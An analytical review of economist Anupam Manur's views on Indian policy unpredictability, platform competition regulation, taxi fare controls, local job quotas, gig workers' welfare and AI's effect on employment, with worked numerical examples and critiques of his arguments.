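Some of Manur's cases are about what economists call time inconsistency. The state offers attractive terms, investors build something they cannot move, and the state then has less reason to honour them. He cites how the state tightened rules on foreign online retailers after they had committed billions, and demanded tax from foreign investors for past years. Other cases, such as sudden price controls on heart stents and caps on cab fares, show what he calls dirigisme, a standing claim to override markets.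 He also objects to informal pressure. When the commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, criticised Indian companies, The Hindu listed Manur among those who thought government should not push firms to buy Indian goods or export, according to Takshashila Institution's *Anupam Manur quoted in the Hindu on the Union Minister for Commerce*.

Other examples come from trade, including abrupt bans on farm exports and what Manur calls an "overnight" licensing regime for laptop imports. The government announced the laptop rule in August 2023 with immediate effect and postponed it the next day.

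The list is persuasive but too broad. Tamil Nadu allowed longer factory shifts and then backed down, and the national government repealed its farm laws after mass protests. Both reversals restored the old rules, and few investors can have built anything that relied on the new ones. Manur also writes as if start-ups still faced the "angel tax" on their fundraising, which the government abolished in 2024. The reforms he wants would also change rules that firms have relied on, such as a tariff that protects a factory, so giving notice and a timetable matters as much as how often rules change.

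Manur says that foreign portfolio investors, who buy shares and bonds, pulled out of India in 2025 and 2026 without waiting for the state to break a commitment. They withdrew nearly $50 billion from Indian shares in 18 months, and The Week's *Currency fragility, capital flight, and an economy under strain* (2026) lists regulatory uncertainty among the reasons, along with high valuations and weak earnings. The withdrawals began well before the 50% American tariff, as BasisPoint Insight's *Rupee Depreciation* points out, so tariffs were not the main cause.

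But many of Manur's cases were years old by then, and investors had bought Indian shares despite them. By 30 November 2026 equity inflows had strengthened and the rupee had recovered, according to BasisPoint Insight's *ANZ's Dhiraj Nim Sees 25-bps RBI Hike in December* (2026), although India had not become noticeably more predictable. His theory should apply more to factories than to shares, which an investor can sell in a day. Direct investment abroad by Indian firms is therefore better evidence. It reached $27 billion in the 2025-26 financial year, nearly double the level two years earlier, and the central bank responded by scrutinising such investment more closely.

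Manur traces the problem to a large welfare state that depends on too narrow a tax base, which leads the government to tax whatever it can reach and avoid any commitment that would stop it. Gupta's figures fit his description of a large welfare state, since subsidies and other transfers make up 42.5% of central government expenses, compared with 25 to 30% in most similar countries. India has a fiscal responsibility law, but governments suffer no penalty for missing its targets. Successive Finance Commissions, which advise on sharing tax revenue between the centre and the states, have recommended an independent fiscal council to monitor the rules, and the government has declined every time. Such a council could make missing a deficit target more embarrassing, but it would not cover decisions on cab fares or laptop licences.

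## Platforms, jobs and artificial intelligence

Manur has long wanted the state to police cab-booking companies, though he does not want ministers to fix their fares. He set out his approach in *How to Regulate Internet Platforms Without Breaking Them* (AsiaGlobal Online, 2018), which opens with two European Commission fines on Google. The first, in 2017, was €2.42 billion for favouring Google's own shopping service in search results. The second, in July 2018, was €4.34 billion for tying Google's browser and search engine to its app store on Android phones.

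### Why users stay with large platforms

Platforms tend to grow large because of network effects, which make a service more useful to each person as more people use it. The effect is direct when users want to reach one another, as with telephones. It is indirect when they want to reach people on the other side of the platform, as with cab apps, where riders want many drivers and drivers want many riders.

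Suppose a driver gets 20 rides a day at 150 rupees each through an established app that keeps 25% of the fares. She takes home 2,250 rupees. A new app keeps only 10%, but it has few customers and can offer her just 5 rides a day, so she would take home 675 rupees. Switching would reduce her daily income by 1,575 rupees, even though she would earn more per ride.

Manur argued that a new platform therefore has to build up both sides of its market quickly, which takes more capital than a small start-up may have. He proposed data portability, which would let a driver take her ratings and trip history to a rival, and interoperability, which would let users of one service deal with users of another. He did not want regulators to target network effects themselves, because the whole business depends on them.

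Portability would help the driver prove her record to the new app, but it would not bring the app any riders. Interoperability could bring riders, but it does not guarantee competition. PhonePe and Google Pay users can already pay each other, and those two apps still dominate UPI. The article also leaves out a simpler way to avoid lock-in, which is that many drivers keep two cab apps open and take whichever ride comes first.

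### Harm to sellers

Competition authorities usually ask whether a company's conduct hurts consumers. Manur wanted them to consider "producer harm" as well, since a platform can satisfy shoppers while harming the businesses that sell through it. His reading list included "Amazon's Antitrust Paradox", a 2017 article in which the American legal scholar Lina Khan similarly argued against judging platforms by consumer prices alone.

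Price parity clauses hurt both sellers and customers. They forbid a seller to charge less elsewhere than on the platform, even on its own website. If a hotel lists a room at 5,000 rupees on a booking site and pays a 15% commission, it keeps 4,250. If it could offer the room directly at 4,400, the guest would save 600 rupees and the hotel would earn 150 more. Manur cited research by Hunold and co-authors, who found that when European authorities had such clauses removed, hotels listed more rooms on the platform and cut prices on their own sites. He wanted regulators to let businesses report the clauses anonymously, and suggested a tribunal for disputes between businesses, similar to a consumer court.

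He thought platforms that compete with their own sellers were a bigger problem. He said that for about 75% of the products Amazon's retail arm sells, the site gives the most prominent offer to Amazon itself or to companies that pay for its services, even when other sellers are much cheaper. He proposed a special panel, appointed in consultation with the company, to inspect its code, data and algorithms for discrimination. Amazon might have to prove, for example, that its retail arm has no access to the data the platform collects on shoppers. The panel would need to be permanent because companies constantly revise their ranking systems.

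The article should limit what counts as "producer harm", but it doesn't. A seller who loses customers to a cheaper rival is also harmed, and a law protecting that seller would have the same fault Manur finds in tariffs. One possible limit, based on his own examples, is to count only practices that stop a seller from winning customers with a better offer, as parity clauses and rigged rankings do.

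Manur also wanted authorities to review any merger that transfers certain kinds or amounts of data. Authorities usually decide which deals to examine by monetary value, and he argued that a start-up bought cheaply may own a valuable network of users. His examples were Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, but WhatsApp is a weak example because it cost 19 billion dollars and American and European regulators examined the deal before approving it. India has since partly addressed this problem with a different test. Since September 2024, companies have had to notify regulators of deals worth more than 2,000 crore rupees if the target does substantial business in India, even if its revenue is small.

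Manur identified a problem in judging predatory pricing, which means setting prices low enough to drive out rivals, but did not solve it. The usual tests treat a price below cost as suspicious, but a platform may sensibly charge one group of users nothing and earn its money from another. Cab companies in India and China gave away rides for months to win market share. A regulator would have to add up what both groups pay before deciding whether the platform was selling at a loss, and even a loss might be an ordinary cost of starting a network.

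### Defaults and browsers

Manur returned to preinstalled browsers in May 2026 in the Takshashila Institution's *Browser Choice vs Defaults*, where he discussed a study of the Digital Markets Act, a European Union law on large platforms. Apple's phones come with the Safari browser and Android phones with Chrome, and many people keep these browsers because installing another is a bother. Under certain conditions, the law requires both systems to show users a list of browsers and ask them to pick one.

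Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, estimated the effect using difference-in-differences. This method compares the change in a group affected by a rule with the change over the same period in an unaffected group, and attributes the gap to the rule. After 15 months, Firefox use was 113% higher on Apple's system and 12% higher on Android than it would have been without the law.

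Manur called this a large shift and concluded that many people who seem content with a default will choose something else if the choice is visible and easy. However, the percentages are relative to Firefox's own usage. If one iPhone user in a hundred had used Firefox without the law, a rise of 113% would make it about two in a hundred, which would greatly help a small rival but barely reduce Safari's lead.

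The gap between the two systems may matter more for policy. As Manur noted, the study links it to Apple showing the list on existing phones as well as new ones, while Android mainly showed it on new ones. His post makes no recommendation for India, where most phones run Android. In 2022 India's competition commission ordered Google to let Android users choose their default search engine when they set up a phone. That rule also reaches people mainly when they buy a new phone.

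Choice screens suit browsers because a browser opens the same web pages no matter how many other people use it. A choice screen for cab apps would be less effective, since most riders would still pick the app with the most drivers.

### The state as price-setter and competitor

Manur also distrusts official prices on platforms. Early in 2024 he wrote two columns against Karnataka's plan to set taxi fares in three bands based on the car's purchase price. Takshashila Institution's *Commentary* page carries the opening of both, one under a line about why a Bangalorean may need 37 tries to book a cab. A car's purchase price has little to do with how many people want a ride at six in the evening. If the fare cannot rise then, fewer drivers offer rides and more riders fail to get one.

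He is also wary of platforms that the government runs or backs. In a column from around 2023, he wrote that the justifications for such ventures were growing thinner. He listed the government's procurement marketplace, its app store and the Open Network for Digital Commerce (ONDC), which lets buyers and sellers on different shopping apps trade with one another. In October 2024, according to the Takshashila Institution, he discussed the government's rise as a competitor on a podcast by The Ken, a business news site.

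ONDC attempts the interoperability that Manur recommended in 2018. The two positions are compatible if the state should require companies to connect their services but not build the network itself. However, public institutions helped build UPI, which is a successful network. The same column denied that UPI is a public good, but by 2026 Manur accepted that its protocol is one.

### A shortage of jobs

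Manur's readily available work on India's jobs crisis consists of short columns and comments to reporters. Two of his colleagues, Krishna and Kataria, wrote the Takshashila Institution's longer treatment, *Addressing the Jobs Crisis* (2022). They estimated that India needs 20 million new jobs a year, because 18 million people turn 18 annually and farming has, by some estimates, over 100 million more workers than it needs. They calculated that this would take economic growth of at least 10% a year and an employment elasticity above 0.4. Employment elasticity is the percentage by which employment grows when output grows by 1%, so their figures imply employment growth of 4% a year, or 20 million jobs in a workforce of roughly 500 million.

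Manur's own comments are mainly about the politics of the job shortage. "We don't demand more jobs but a share of jobs," he said in *How politics over jobs alienates migrants*, a 2024 article in The Migration Story. That July, Karnataka's cabinet had approved a draft bill to reserve 50% of management jobs and 70% of other jobs for local people, then withdrawn it within 48 hours after companies protested.

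He predicted that quotas would make the shortage worse. They raise the cost of complying with the law and discourage investment, so firms employ fewer people, and states respond with even stricter quotas. Suppose a factory wants 100 workers, and 50 suitable locals and 50 suitable migrants apply. If locals must hold 70% of the jobs, the factory can hire all 50 locals but only 21 migrants. It employs 71 people instead of 100, and no more locals than it would have hired without the quota.

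The result depends on a shortage of suitable locals. If 70 had applied, the quota would have moved 20 jobs from migrants to locals without reducing the total. The Migration Story cites a 2021 news report that Andhra Pradesh's 75% quota started slowly, partly because too few locals had the necessary training, which supports Manur's argument, at least for that state. He also argued that migrants who lose such jobs send less money home, and that many return to farming or other work that produces little.

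Scarcity only partly explains these laws. Karnataka's bill required local candidates to read, write and speak Kannada, which suggests that identity politics mattered too. When a court struck down Haryana's quota in 2023, Manur raised the possibility that courts alone might not end demand for such laws. He wrote that it was "easy and tempting" to dismiss the affair as a bad policy that judges had corrected. The demand persisted, and Karnataka's cabinet approved its bill the following year.

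Manur's statement that India is not creating enough jobs needs some qualification. *India's Jobs in Transition* (Ahmed, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found in official survey data that employment grew between 2018 and 2025, but that much of the increase was in agricultural self-employment and low-skilled non-farm work. This suggests that the shortage is largely of productive jobs.

### Gig work

Apps have created many of the new jobs in cities. NITI Aayog estimated that India had 7.7 million gig workers in 2020-21 and would have 23.5 million by 2029-30, or 4.1% of the workforce, according to PRS Legislative Research's *State Legislative Brief*.

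According to Mint's *Indian gig workers ought to get a well-crafted social security net*, Manur thinks "gig work" is the wrong name for driving a taxi or delivering food through an app, because these jobs are the main occupation of most people who do them in India. In his 2018 article he had already observed that Uber avoids labour laws and minimum wages by treating drivers as partners instead of employees. In a later column on a survey of food delivery workers, he wrote that their wages were not growing rapidly.

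Even so, he was cautious when Rajasthan passed India's first state law on gig workers' welfare in 2023. He said policymakers should look at outcomes as well as intentions, and that a welfare board with power over all major decisions might start "taking arbitrary decisions" and become "politicised", according to Takshashila Institution's *Anupam Manur quoted in The Times of India on social security*. The law could reduce that risk by setting the main benefits and contributions itself, leaving the board to administer them.

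His point about the name also bears on who pays for the benefits, which Rajasthan's law finances with a fee on each transaction. If the platform cuts pay to cover the fee, people who deliver food as a sideline can stop, but people who depend on the work cannot easily leave, so they may bear much of the cost. The scheme can still be worth having if they value the insurance more than the pay they lose.

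### Artificial intelligence

Little by Manur on AI has come to light beyond his 2026 remark about AI-powered payment scams.

His colleagues Goswami, Krishna and Chawla argued in *AI Adoption* (2024) that AI takes over tasks, not whole jobs, and was unlikely to cause mass unemployment in the near future. They expected costs, changes to working processes and the need to assess risks to delay its use, and advised policymakers to help people learn new skills.

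The evidence for India is still thin. In early 2026 the Government of India's *Economic Survey 2025-26* said that researchers had reached no definitive conclusions about AI, partly because it was so new. The Isaac Centre for Public Policy's *AI won't create India's jobs crisis, but it could deepen it* (2026) gives reason for particular concern about educated young people, because they already have fewer middle-skilled jobs to apply for and AI threatens the cognitive work that many of them trained to do. The centre recommends AI training for specific groups, more jobs in which people work alongside the technology, and productive work outside farming.
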